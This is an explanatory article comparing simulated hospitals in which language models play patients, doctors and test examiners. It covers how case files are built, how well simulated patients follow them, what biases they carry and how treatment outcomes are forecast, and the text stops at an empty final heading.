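# Simulated hospitals with language-model doctors: how they are built, how the doctors learn, and how reliable they are in complicated cases

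## What a simulated treatment loop is

A simulated hospital is a computer program in which language models play the people in a medical case. One model plays the patient, another plays the doctor, and often a third supplies test results. Researchers build these hospitals to test how well a language model handles a patient, and sometimes to let it practise. Of the two best-known examples, *AI Hospital* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests models in a consultation without teaching them. *Agent Hospital* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) follows a patient from the first symptom to recovery, and its doctors learn from the cases they treat.

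The treatment loop is the full course of a case, from onset of illness through triage, consultation, tests, diagnosis and treatment to follow-up. It is a loop because a patient who does not recover comes back and the sequence starts again. Most simulated hospitals cover only the middle stages.

### How one model plays the patient and another the doctor

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text that plausibly continues it. An agent is a language model running inside an ordinary program. The outer program gives the model a role and a goal, passes messages to it, carries out the actions it names, such as ordering a blood test, and shows it the results before its next action. Ardic (2026), a short review of clinical AI agents, defines them by planning towards a goal, using tools and adjusting to intermediate results, and treats memory as useful but optional. The base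 model is the language model before anyone adds memory or further training.

The text an agent receives determines whether it plays the patient or the doctor. The patient agent gets a prompt (the text a model reads before it answers) containing a case file of symptoms and history, with an instruction to answer the doctor's questions from that file. The doctor agent gets no case file, only an instruction to question the patient, order tests, diagnose and propose treatment. The examiner agent, which some systems call a measurement agent, holds the test results and releases each one only on request. Within a conversation, a language model can draw only on its training and its prompt, so the same base model can play both patient and doctor without the doctor seeing the patient's file. In *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 played the patient even in the runs where GPT-4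 was also the doctor under test.

A sample case from Fan and colleagues shows how knowledge is divided among the agents. The patient agent reports a lump on the left side of the neck and a feeling of something stuck in the throat. The doctor agent asks about size, growth, fever, weight loss and family history, and learns that the lump is round and about 3 cm across. It then recommends an ultrasound and a CT scan. The patient agent takes the request to the examiner agent, which reports nodules on both sides of the thyroid. No agent would have mentioned the nodules if the doctor agent had not asked for a scan. A thyroid function test and a needle biopsy come back normal, and the doctor agent concludes that the nodules are probably benign and should be checked every six to twelve months.

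### The eight events of Agent Hospital

Li and colleagues drew their hospital as a two-dimensional game map with 16 areas and staffed it with 14 doctor agents and four nurse agents. The other characters are residents, who stay healthy until the program gives them a disease. Their worked example is a resident called Kenneth Morgan.

1. Onset. Morgan wakes up with a skin condition. The program has picked his disease at random from a fixed set and given it one of three grades of severity. A language model has written his complete record, including symptoms, test results, correct diagnosis and treatment. The hospital's staff cannot see this record.
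2. Triage. Morgan describes his symptoms to a nurse agent, Katherine Li, who decides which department he needs and sends him to dermatology.
3. Registration. He signs in at the counter and waits his turn.
4. Consultation. The dermatologist agent, Robert Thompson, hears what the symptoms are and how long they have lasted, then chooses a test. In the first version of the system each patient gets only one.
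5. Examination. Morgan goes to the right department for the test, and the program releases a result that the language model wrote in advance.
6. Diagnosis. Thompson weighs the symptoms and the result and names a disease from a list of candidates.
7. Dispensary. Thompson chooses among three treatment plans, for mild, moderate and severe illness, and Morgan collects his medicine.
8. Convalescence. Morgan goes home. The program puts his symptoms, diagnosis and treatment into a template, from which a language model predicts how he fares. If he improves, he recovers a little each day. If he gets worse, he books another visit for the next day.

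Residents who recover can fall ill again with something else, so the hospital never runs out of patients.

Li and colleagues scored three decisions made during the eight events: the choice of test, the diagnosis and the choice of treatment plan. In the first version, these were multiple-choice tasks with sixteen tests, eight diseases and three plans to choose from. All eight diseases were respiratory, so Morgan's skin condition illustrates the loop, but the first experiments did not test it. The January 2025 version expanded the range to 339 diseases in 21 departments.

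Learning also uses only part of the loop. In the method that Li and colleagues call MedAgent-Zero, a doctor agent stores the cases it answered correctly in a case base (the "medical record library" of the first version) and writes rules from its mistakes into an experience base. When a new patient arrives, the system retrieves the most similar stored cases and rules and adds them to the prompt. The loop supplies the patients and the setting, but an answer counts as correct if it agrees with the hidden record, regardless of whether the simulated patient later gets better.

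In *MedAgentSim*, Almansoori, Kumar and Cholakkal (2025) make a related criticism of earlier game-style hospital simulations, which gave the doctor agent a ready-made report on the patient instead of making it draw out the facts. The criticism is at least partly fair for Agent Hospital's scored tasks, because the prompt for choosing a test already contains the patient's symptoms and the score doesn't depend on whether the doctor asked good questions.

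### Why a good exam score is not enough

The usual measure of medical knowledge in language models is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing examinations. Models now score close to the maximum. According to Schmidgall and colleagues, the best score on questions of this kind rose from 38.1% in September 2021 to 90.2% in November 2023, while the pass mark for humans is 60%. In later tests by Li and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-preview answered about 95% of MedQA correctly without using a simulated hospital or stored cases.

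An exam question gives the model the patient's age, complaint, history and findings, and someone has already chosen which facts to include. A real patient initially provides far less information. In the 506 Chinese case records behind AI Hospital, the opening complaint contains 1.7 symptoms on average, while the full record contains 6.8. The records also mention 769 different tests, although Fan and colleagues concede that this count may be too high. The doctor agent has to ask about the missing symptoms, choose a few tests out of hundreds, and judge when it knows enough to stop. A model that recognises a disease from a complete description can still fail to ask the patient about the symptoms it needs to make the diagnosis.

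AgentClinic tested this by turning MedQA questions into consultations. The doctor agent had up to 20 exchanges with the patient and measurement agents, after which a moderator agent compared its diagnosis with the correct one. Some models' accuracy fell below a tenth of what they had scored on the original questions, and MedQA scores only weakly predicted consultation scores. Having to gather the facts may not explain the whole drop, because the consultations also removed the answer options, which makes the task harder too. A second result isolates fact-gathering better. When AgentClinic cut the limit from 20 exchanges to ten, which gave GPT-4 fewer chances to ask questions but left its medical knowledge unchanged, its accuracy fell from 52% to 25%. AI Hospital also isolates fact-gathering by comparing consultations with one-step diagnosis, in which the model receives the complete case file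 at once instead of asking questions and choosing tests. GPT-4 scored roughly half as well on diagnosis when it had to run the consultation itself.

Those results come from models that are now outdated, but the format is still in use. *Medmarks* (2026), a large suite of medical tests for language models, includes AgentClinic with the same default of 20 turns. Results for newer models vary widely. *MedEvoEval* (Zhang, 2026) ran four recent models through 80 simulated outpatient visits built from MedQA material, with at most ten actions per visit. The best model, GLM-5, got the diagnosis fully right in 37.5% of cases. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, had a physician agent question a patient agent in cases drawn from real hospital records. There GPT-5.2 reached 90.7%, and the best model running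 on local machines, Qwen-3.5, reached 90.0%. The second study covers only seven conditions and marks answers differently, so the gap between 37.5% and 90% reflects the cases and marking as well as the models. Neither figure shows how much the same model would have gained from seeing the whole file.

A consultation also reveals habits that an exam cannot, such as requesting tests that return nothing. In MedEvoEval, Kimi-K2.5 came close to GLM-5 on the overall quality of its answers (0.579 against 0.622 on a scale from 0 to 1), but on average about 19% of the tests it requested in a case returned nothing, against 5% for GLM-5. On a ward, such requests would waste time and money. However, the survey *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) states that success in simulated cases does not establish clinical validity.

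### Where the idea came from

Researchers simulate the consultation because they were dissatisfied with fixed questions, but the hospital around it comes from research on simulating social life. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues published *Generative Agents*, which describes Smallville, a small game-like town whose inhabitants are language-model agents that plan their days and talk to one another. Li and colleagues cite the project as a model and built their map in the same way. MedAgentSim builds directly on Smallville and reuses its game artwork. Smallville was an experiment in believable behaviour, and its residents had no particular task to get better at. Li and colleagues asked whether living in such a world could make an agent better at a job, and they chose medicine partly because a hospital contains several tasks that are easy to score.

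AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, inspired MedAgent-Zero's approach to learning. AlphaGo Zero started from the rules and improved by playing against itself, without studying human games. It used reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. MedAgent-Zero is similar in that nobody labels the practice cases by hand, because the process that invents a patient also records the right answer. Practice can therefore run to tens of thousands of cases in a few days. A 2026 survey, *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, describes this kind of autonomous practice in simulated clinics as the most advanced way to train medical agents.

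MedAgent-Zero is less like AlphaGo Zero than its name suggests. It doesn't change the model's weights and only adds text to the prompt. More importantly, the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas the symptoms of influenza B in Agent Hospital are generated by a language model from textbook knowledge. Li and colleagues had people check the generated material for medical sense, which helps. But a doctor agent that practises on these patients may still learn the quirks of the model that generated them along with the medicine. A fair test therefore needs held-out cases, which the agent never met while learning, and preferably some that no language model wrote.

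### The main systems compared

Six systems show how much of the loop researchers have simulated. The newest is MIRA, an agent that works in a simulated hospital record system. According to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), its developers recreated more than 500 real cases in a simulated emergency department, where MIRA could order tests, prescribe medicines, schedule procedures and decide whether to admit patients.

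| System | Described by | Stages simulated | Does the doctor agent learn? | Does the illness change after treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Hospital | Fan and colleagues | Consultation of up to ten turns, with tests on request; ends in a written diagnosis and treatment plan | No | No |
| Agent Hospital | Li and colleagues | All eight, from onset to convalescence | Yes, through a case base and an experience base | Yes; a patient who gets worse returns |
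| AgentClinic | Schmidgall and colleagues | Consultation, tests, diagnosis | Optional, through a notebook that it keeps from case to case | No |
| MedAgentSim | Almansoori and colleagues | Consultation, tests and scans, diagnosis | Yes, through stores of correct cases and corrected mistakes | No |
| MedEvoEval | Zhang | First outpatient visit: consultation, tests, diagnosis, management plan | Optional, through short written rules from earlier cases | No |
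| MIRA | TU Dresden | Emergency visit: history, tests, diagnosis, prescriptions, procedures, admission | None reported | None reported |

AI Hospital and MedEvoEval both ask the doctor agent for a treatment plan, but the case ends once a judge has compared the plan with a reference, so neither simulates the patient taking the treatment. AgentClinic goes slightly further by asking the patient agent, after the consultation, to rate from 1 to 10 how likely it is to follow the treatment. This rating measures the impression the doctor made, but AgentClinic doesn't simulate the treatment's effect on the disease either.

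Of the systems not in the table, Google's AMIE comes closest to the later part of the loop. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary of the research, describes a comparison of AMIE with 21 primary care physicians over 100 multi-visit scenarios. The system had to reason about how the disease progressed and responded to treatment. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026) that the patients were actors with scripts. In Agent Hospital, by contrast, the program generates the next visit from the treatment the doctor agent chose.

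## Building the simulated patients and their test results

A simulated patient starts as a case file, which must contain what the patient can tell the doctor, what the tests would show, and the correct diagnosis. AI Hospital takes its files from real medical records, MedEvoEval converts examination questions, and Agent Hospital has a language model write them. The source of the files largely determines which kinds of illness a doctor agent will see, and sometimes whether correct reasoning leads to the correct diagnosis.

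### Records, exam questions and invented patients

Fan and colleagues collected records from iiyi.com, a Chinese website that publishes clinical cases, and kept the 506 that were complete. From each record, they gave the patient agent the history of the illness, past illnesses and habits, and gave the examiner agent the physical examination findings and test results. They kept the original doctor's diagnosis, reasoning and treatment out of the conversation and used them as the answer key. GPT-4 wrote a short opening complaint for each patient, and GPT-3.5 played both the patient and the examiner.

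The split reflects what a real patient would know, which includes the cough but not the white cell count. It also relies on the original doctors having been right. To check this, Fan and colleagues hired doctors from the ten most common subspecialties to review five records each. The reviewers found the diagnosis, reasoning and treatment plan all fundamentally correct in 94% of the records. If that rate holds for the whole set, about 30 of the 506 answer keys contain an obvious error, and a doctor agent that handles one of those cases correctly may lose marks for it.

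Zhang built MedEvoEval from MedQA material. The conversion separates facts that a patient could report from findings that only a test could reveal.

- The patient view holds age, sex, complaint, history and anything else the patient could tell a doctor.
- The examination view lists test names and their results, with the names standardised against a fixed catalogue.
- The manager view holds the correct diagnosis, other names for it that also count, and marking points for the evidence and the management plan.

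Two physicians checked the same 50 conversions, and both judged that the original diagnosis had survived in all 50.

In Agent Hospital, Li and colleagues' program first chooses a disease. A language model then writes the patient's file, always starting with basic facts such as age and sex, then medical history, then symptoms, and finally test reports. The medical facts come from the Baidu Health Encyclopedia, a Chinese reference site with an entry for each disease. For example, Kenneth Morgan, the resident with the skin condition, has shingles. People over 50 are more likely to get shingles, so the model could make him 55. Shingles is also more likely in people who have had chickenpox, and the model wrote his medical history to fit. A quality-control agent then checks the finished file against the reference material.

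The best argument for using real records is their realism. Many patients in AI Hospital have several diseases at once, most commonly conditions such as type 2 diabetes, irregular heartbeat, high blood pressure and high blood lipids, and hardly any two records contain the same combination. Real records also contain details that nobody chose to make a diagnosis possible, but they are in short supply. AI Hospital's 506 cases are enough to test a doctor but few for one to practise on, and more than 84% come from surgery, internal medicine, or obstetrics and gynaecology. All the records are Chinese, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to other languages and medical systems.

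Researchers can generate a practically unlimited number of patients. Li and colleagues made 20,000 practice patients and 200 test patients for each clinical department and task, and gave one respiratory doctor agent 50,000 patients. They can also set the patients' age, sex, country and disease, which would let a researcher simulate the patients of a particular region or a disease that few hospitals see. Privacy is also easier to protect, because the generated records don't describe real people. Fan and colleagues protected privacy by using records that the website had already published without identifying details, but a hospital that wanted to simulate its own patients would find this harder.

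Exam questions offer some of each advantage, since experts wrote them, they come with an agreed answer, and they raise few privacy concerns. Zhang converted 700, more than Fan and colleagues had but far fewer than 20,000. But the resulting patients have few irrelevant complaints, because the questions had no room for them. MedQA is also public, so a base model's training data may include the original questions and answers, and keeping the answer in the manager view doesn't help with that.

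Control over the mix of patients is only useful if someone sets the mix from real data, because language models are bad at setting it themselves. *PsychBench* (Keough, 2026) compared 28,800 simulated mental-health profiles from four models, including Gemini-3-Flash and GLM-4.7, with two large US health surveys. The profiles were individually plausible but collectively misrepresented the population. The review *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* reports large analyses which found that model-written teaching cases also departed substantially from real disease prevalence and often over-represented stereotyped groups.

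### One disease at a time

Agent Hospital's order of writing has a consequence that no later check can repair. Write *d* for the disease, *b* for the basic facts, *h* for the history, *s* for the symptoms and *r* for the test reports. Given *d*, the probability of a particular patient is

p(b | d) × p(h | d, b) × p(s | d, b, h) × p(r | d, b, h, s).

Every term depends on the same *d*, so a second illness can enter only through *h*, as background. Morgan has high blood pressure, for example, but his history already lists it, so his doctor doesn't have to discover it. The model writes his test reports from the reference material on shingles.

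A patient may be breathless because of both heart failure and chronic lung disease, with neither illness explaining all the symptoms. A doctor who diagnoses only one has missed part of the problem. Agent Hospital would have to make this person either a heart patient or a lung patient. The model could still add lung disease to a heart patient's history and let it affect the symptoms, but the answer key would name only one disease, and a doctor agent could score full marks by finding that one.

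The quality check probably narrows the range further. It compares each patient with an encyclopedia entry, which describes the disease on its own. A patient whose symptoms differ from the entry, as they often do when two illnesses overlap, looks like a mistake. The check also can't catch errors in the encyclopedia, because the patient's facts came from the same source.

The program could easily be changed to draw two diseases instead of one, but writing the patient would be harder because the effects of two diseases don't simply add up. One disease can mask the other's symptoms, and a drug for one can distort the tests for the other. Even the entry for a single disease takes some interpreting. The COVID-19 entry that Li and colleagues reproduce has a single list ranging from a dry throat to multiple organ failure, and the model has to select the items that belong together in one patient.

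Exam questions have a similar limitation, since most have one best answer. Of the three systems, only AI Hospital regularly presents patients with several diseases, and it does so because real patients have them. *Large Language Model-Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education* (2026), a systematic review, notes that evaluations of simulated patients with several coexisting diseases are still limited.

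### When the file has no result for a test

A real record contains only the tests that one doctor ordered for one patient, 3.5 on average in AI Hospital, and a doctor agent may reasonably want a test that isn't there. The examiner agent refuses a request that is vague or names no test. If the request is clear but the record has no matching result, it reports no abnormalities.

For most missing tests this is a fair guess. Someone with a broken wrist would probably have had a normal thyroid test. But suppose the record describes a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The original doctors strongly suspected it, so they went straight to a CT scan of the lung arteries, which found the clot. They skipped the D-dimer, a blood test that is nearly always raised when there is a fresh clot. The doctor agent has less information at this point, so it takes the more cautious route and asks for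 the D-dimer first. The examiner agent finds no D-dimer in the record and reports no abnormalities. A normal D-dimer is a standard reason for ruling out an embolism without a scan in a patient who doesn't seem to be at high risk, so the doctor agent reasons soundly from a false result and drops the right diagnosis.

The gaps are also not random. Doctors skip a test when they expect to learn nothing from it, sometimes because the patient is so plainly ill that the result would certainly be abnormal. In those cases, where accuracy matters, the default normal result is wrong.

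The thyroid consultation from AI Hospital may include an invented normal result. The needle biopsy came back as "Normal", although a biopsy report would ordinarily describe the cells, and the doctor agent went on to call the nodules benign. Fan and colleagues do not say whether the record included a biopsy. If it didn't, the most reassuring finding in the consultation was the examiner agent's default answer. The rule also affects the comparison between consultation and one-step diagnosis, because a model given the complete file never receives an invented normal result. Some of the accuracy lost in consultation may therefore come from the examiner agent's invented results.

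MedEvoEval handles the gap more safely. If a test isn't available for the case, the program returns nothing and logs the request. The doctor agent can then see that it has no new information and try another test. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests chat assistants on 200 medical cases with simulated patients and caregivers, applies the same principle to what the patient knows. For example, if a case doesn't mention allergies, the simulated patient may not claim to have none.

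MedEvoEval also deducts up to 0.1 from a doctor agent's overall utility score, depending on the share of its requested tests that returned nothing. A sensible test that the exam question didn't mention lowers the score as much as a pointless one. Some of the 19% of Kimi-K2.5's requests that came back empty may therefore have been medically reasonable.

Generated patients have an advantage here that Li and colleagues don't emphasize. A model given the diagnosis can write a result for any test, including a raised D-dimer for the patient with the clot. The result would be invented but would at least agree with the diagnosis.

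### How well patient agents keep to their files

A good patient record helps only if the model playing the patient follows it. Fan and colleagues ran 50 consultations with each of four doctor models and labelled the patient agent's answers by hand, 378 to 472 per doctor model. Every answer was relevant to the question, and 98.1% to 99.7% were honest, meaning that they agreed with the patient's part of the record. The examiner agent understood at least 98.2% of test requests and returned the matching result, but this figure doesn't measure whether a result of "no abnormalities" was medically true.

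These are high figures for GPT-3.5, and newer work suggests that the remaining errors tend to occur where the patient's file lacks the relevant information. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), a small study with 16 interviews, the simulated patients kept to their files on 18 of 20 points. In one of the two failures, a patient contradicted a file that listed no alcohol by mentioning occasional wine. In the other, the file did not mention past psychotherapy, and the patient described having had some when asked in one session but denied it in two others. A doctor agent that questioned such a patient twice could get two different histories, neither based on the file.

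In *DIPSY* (2026), a simulation of psychiatric interviews, the program first searches the patient's hidden profile for an item that answers the question, and then the model writes the reply. If the program finds none, the patient has to express uncertainty or report that the symptom is absent. Expressing uncertainty is harmless, but reporting absence has the same weakness as AI Hospital's examiner unless the profile lists every symptom the patient has.

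Agreement with the file is a low standard for a patient agent. An agent that recited its entire file in reply to "What brings you in today?" would meet it, but would leave the doctor agent with nothing to find out.

### Patients who say too much

Simulated patients tend to volunteer too much information. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) lists oversharing and lack of diversity as their most common problems. In *Patients With Personality*, Schlager, Jungmann and colleagues (2026) illustrate oversharing with a patient who answers a doctor's opening question by giving the duration of the chest pain to a tenth of an hour, its severity out of ten, a blood pressure reading, two drugs, and the age at which the patient's father died of a heart attack.

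Simulated patients usually disclose information too early because the model has the whole record in its prompt and tends to give helpful answers. *MentalHospital* (2026) tested this with psychiatric patients built from health records. Three clinicians rated the patients' answers to 12 set questions without knowing how each version was built. When the model received the whole record, its answers were reasonably accurate, but the clinicians found them unconvincing. Having the model recall only the parts of the record relevant to each question reduced both invented facts and premature disclosure.

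*LLMs Can Simulate Standardized Patients via Agent Coevolution* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes EvoPatient, a system in which the patient agent learns restraint through practice. The main learner is the patient, whereas in Agent Hospital it is the doctor. EvoPatient aims to replace standardised patients, the actors whom medical schools train to play a case consistently. The researchers write down the general requirements for such an actor. When a doctor agent asks a question, the program retrieves the relevant part of the medical record and selects the requirements that apply, and the patient agent answers. If the answer passes a quality check, the program stores it with its question, records and requirements. When a similar question comes up, the program adds the stored answers to the prompt as examples. The model's weights never change, and the practice took ten hours over 200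 cases.

Du and colleagues scored the answers from 0 to 1 on three measures. Faithfulness is how well an answer agrees with the record and the actor's requirements. Robustness is how well it avoids revealing what a doctor shouldn't learn so easily, such as the name of the disease. Relevance is how close the answer is in meaning to the question, computed from numerical representations of the two texts.

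| Method | Relevance | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Two fixed examples in the prompt | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| EvoPatient | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Almost all the gain is in faithfulness and robustness. The small change in relevance means little, because a patient can score well on it by repeating the question's words. Faithfulness covers following the requirements as well as the facts, so the score of 0.88 is not a worse result than AI Hospital's 98% or more for honesty. Two examples alone raise faithfulness from 0.56 to 0.74, and a builder without time for ten hours of practice could use them immediately.

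Schlager and colleagues control more explicitly what each patient reveals. They give each patient a position on six personality traits, including honesty, extraversion and agreeableness. The program then tracks a hidden state that determines how the patient talks and what it may reveal at each turn. Repeated and targeted questions bring out more. For example, when the doctor asks about heart problems in the family, the patient says that Dad had something with his heart, and the doctor has to follow up.

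Schlager and colleagues based their test on 30 recorded visits to primary-care doctors at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Nine clinicians rated a total of 540 conversations without knowing which kind of patient they were reading. They judged 75% of the conversations with the new simulator realistic, against at most 30% for earlier simulators. But they judged only 47% of the real visits realistic, which is a reason for caution about the other figures, since a simulator can hardly resemble real patients more than real patients do. The ratings seem to measure how well a conversation matches the clinicians' idea of a patient, and a recorded visit may score lower because real people ramble or leave things out.

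Two other results from the same work are better evidence because they use the real encounters as the standard. The new simulated patients revealed information at about the same pace as the real ones, whereas earlier simulators revealed most of it at the start. The doctor models' error rate in spotting circumstances in a patient's life that should change the care was also closest to the rate in the real visits when they used the new patients. Earlier simulators made this task too easy because their patients volunteered the answer. A doctor agent's score in a simulated consultation depends partly on how readily its patients volunteer information, and two simulations with identical case files can rank the same model quite differently.

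*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation* objects that the patient's willingness to talk in this design still doesn't depend on how the doctor behaves or on any trust that has built up. The psychiatric intake study suggests that this omission matters, because one clinician's sympathetic remark that the patient couldn't fight their way out of the numbness drew a fuller disclosure than the question before it.

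### Patients who are too typical

The other common fault is a lack of diversity, which is harder to see because each patient looks fine alone. *The Average Patient* (2026) showed this by interviewing simulated patients about the nine symptoms in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. When the researchers specified only how severe the depression was, 97.5% to 100% of the simulated patients had all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts, compared with 49% to 85% of real people with the same total scores.

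The interview accounts for some of this lack of variety. When the researchers put real people's symptom profiles through the same procedure, the resulting patients were also more alike than they should have been. Even against that baseline, the simulated patients were 2.9 to 4.6 times less varied. With a set of 12 more detailed personas, the difference fell to between 1.6 and 2.2 times. A doctor agent that practises on such patients sees every disease with its full list of symptoms and gets little experience with patients who have only some of them.

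Simulated patients who seem typical can also be stereotyped. Yesil (2026), in *AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes*, summarises a preprint on an audit of simulated patients in a single scenario, in which a clinician decides whether to offer preventive medicine against HIV. The researchers tested 216 combinations of six demographic characteristics, running 20 conversations with fixed questions for each combination, or 4,320 in total. Anal sex featured in the cases of 100% of gay men, 83% of bisexual men and 3% of heterosexual men. The six characteristics together explained 32% of the variation in the patients' overall sexual risk. A trainee who learned from these patients would learn to judge risk by identity, and might not think to offer the medicine to someone who needed it but didn't fit the stereotype.

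The audit's most useful finding for builders is that bias entered both when the model wrote the case and when it played the patient, and that the two biases could cancel out. The model wrote women as heavier drinkers in the case files but played them as lighter drinkers, so the finished consultations looked unbiased. Anyone who checked only the conversations would have missed both errors. One scenario can't show how common this is in other areas of medicine, but it does show that the case files and the role-play need separate checks. Using real records, as AI Hospital does, removes most of the bias in the case files but not the bias in the role-play, while Agent Hospital is exposed to both.

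Agent Hospital also lets its doctors turn what they see into rules. Morgan's doctor retrieves a rule from the experience base that people over 50 are likely to get shingles, and the model used that same fact to choose Morgan's age. This rule happens to be true, but a doctor agent that practised on the patients in the audit could learn a rule against asking heterosexual men about anal sex in the same way.

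## Simulating what happens after treatment

Agent Hospital is the only one of the main simulated hospitals where treatment affects the illness. Li and colleagues give a template of the symptoms, diagnosis and prescribed plan to a language model, which predicts once whether the patient improves or has to come back the next day.

### Three grades of illness, three plans

Each disease has its own treatment plans for mild, moderate and severe illness. For COVID-19, the mild plan is bed rest, good nutrition and an antiviral drug. The moderate plan includes fever reduction, lying face down and different antivirals. The severe plan includes lying face down for at least 12 hours a day, support for breathing and circulation, and intravenous antibodies.

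Choosing among three such plans leaves out most of what makes prescribing difficult. The plans name drugs without doses, so a doctor agent can't give too much or too little. The program doesn't track side effects or drug interactions. The mild COVID-19 plan includes ritonavir, which slows the breakdown of many other medicines, so a real doctor would first ask what else the patient takes. The model predicts only a change in health, so the doctor agent gets no new oxygen level or blood pressure to base its next decision on. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their doctors can recommend only high-level plans.

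The forecast is least trustworthy when the doctor agent is wrong. If the template contains the doctor's own diagnosis, a misdiagnosis means that the model receives a disease the patient doesn't have and a plan that suits that disease. The model could then reasonably predict a recovery. Li and colleagues' real-world comparison wouldn't reveal this error, because it uses MedQA questions, which test the doctor agent and not the course of the patients' illnesses.

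### What the doctor agents learn from

People often describe Agent Hospital as a simulation whose doctors learn from whether their patients recover. Li and colleagues encourage this reading. They write that a case enters the doctor's records if the doctor has "successfully treated" the patient. They also argue that real doctors often never hear how a treatment turned out, and that the simulation makes learning possible by supplying this information.

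In the published method, however, the doctor agent learns only from whether its choice matches the patient's hidden record, and the predicted change in health only determines whether the patient comes back. Li and colleagues also generated the training patients in advance, so the doctor agents would apparently have learned the same things if the simulation had left out recovery at home.

The stored answer for treatment is the plan that matches the patient's grade of severity, so choosing a treatment means judging severity. The first version divided its 10,000 practice patients almost equally among the three grades, so a doctor agent would guess right about a third of the time. The January 2025 version still lists treatment among the doctors' tasks, but its results for the 21 clinical departments cover only tests and diagnosis.

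A score based on a stored answer doesn't rely on a language model's forecast, but it can be wrong if the record is wrong. Li and colleagues print one complete record from the first version, for a different patient also called Kenneth Morgan, whose stored diagnosis is a severe common cold. He has lost his sense of smell and taste, his CT scan shows the hazy patches often seen in COVID-19, and a nucleic acid test is positive for the virus that causes it. COVID-19 is one of the eight diseases that the doctor agent can choose from. A doctor agent that chose it would get no credit, and would then treat a sensible diagnosis as a mistake to learn from.

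Treatment raises a further problem because there is often more than one good answer. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, point out that two physicians may treat the same patient differently even with the same information. In one MedQA question that Li and colleagues analyse, the patient has an overactive thyroid, and the correct answer is methimazole, which makes the gland produce less hormone. One rival method chose radioiodine, which also treats the cause but which Li and colleagues consider unsuitable for someone of this patient's age and sex. Another chose propranolol, which slows the heart and eases the symptoms but does not treat the disease. Scoring against a stored answer gives both choices zero, even though radioiodine is a recognised treatment for the disease.

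Learning from recovery could be worse. Propranolol works within hours, while methimazole takes weeks, so a doctor agent trained on how its patients felt the next day would learn to prescribe propranolol. Many patients also recover whatever the doctor does. Four of the eight diseases in the first version are colds, acute rhinitis and two types of influenza, which usually clear up without specific treatment. A doctor agent could learn from those recoveries only if it knew how the same patient would have done with a different treatment plan.

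### Forecasts learned from hospital records

Researchers can instead train a model on what happened to real patients. *EHRWorld* (Mu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 110,513 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. The model receives the patient's basic facts and diagnoses, the events of the stay so far, and the doctor's new orders. It predicts the result of any test ordered. For a drug or procedure, it predicts nothing straight away but adds the order to the history, where it can affect later predictions.

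Mu and colleagues tested the model on 579 stays of patients who were not in the training data. The model predicted each stay from admission to discharge, using the real doctors' orders and its own earlier predictions. The largest version came within 25% of the recorded value for 71.6% of numerical results, compared with 67.4% for GPT-5.2, a general model working from a prompt. When both models could see the true history before each prediction, the figures were 80.6% and 78.9%. GPT-5.2's predictions therefore drift further from the real patient's course than the other model's do as the stay goes on. This is a concern for Agent Hospital, which also relies on a general model with a prompt, although for a much less demanding task.

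The headline comparison overstates the role of drift. The specialised model had a combined score of 0.765 and GPT-5.2 had 0.618, but about four-fifths of that gap comes from non-numeric results, such as bacterial cultures. GPT-5.2 was already far behind on those when it could see the true history.

The diagnoses that the model receives also come from the discharge summary, which doctors write at the end of the stay, so a complication from day five can be part of the model's input on day one. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a review of such simulators, describes a study in which moving later diagnoses back to admission substantially inflated measured accuracy. In a simulated hospital, if a drug had damaged the real patient's kidneys, the simulated patient could have the kidney damage on file even if the doctor agent never prescribed the drug. Mu and colleagues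 did not test whether their model can compare treatments, and they list this as a limitation.

Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models*, looked at the effect of treatment more directly. Their model divides a stay into six-hour periods and compresses the vital signs, test results and basic facts of each period into a list of 128 numbers, *z*. It then predicts the next period as

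*z*(next) = *z*(now) + *F* × [*z*(now) − *z*(previous)].

*F* is a matrix that depends on the patient's current state and on which of five kinds of drug the patient is receiving: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, painkillers, sedatives, or vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. It adjusts the size and direction of the patient's most recent change. If nothing changed in the last six hours, the bracket is zero and no drug has any effect in the model, a weakness that Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The model also does not account for doses, because its input records only whether the patient received each kind of drug.

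To check the simulated effects, Lee and colleagues matched patients who had received a drug with similar patients who hadn't. They simulated giving the drug to the untreated patients and compared the predicted response with the observed difference between the two groups. Predicted and observed responses had an average correlation of 0.40 for the same drug and 0.25 for different drugs, so much of the predicted response is common to all five treatments. With that common part removed, the correlations were 0.28 for the same drug and −0.07 for different drugs, which suggests that the model learned something specific about each drug.

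Even so, these results do not measure the drugs' effects. Doctors give vasopressors to patients whose blood pressure is falling, and matching can only adjust for the recorded reasons for treatment. Lee and colleagues warn against reading their results as causal effects or treatment advice. Building pharmacology into the model is another way to keep simulated drugs realistic. PHYSIO WORLD, one of the models in the review by Fan, Cong and colleagues, uses 70 rules about 28 drugs to ensure that each predicted effect at least goes in the right direction.

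### When a forecast can guide treatment

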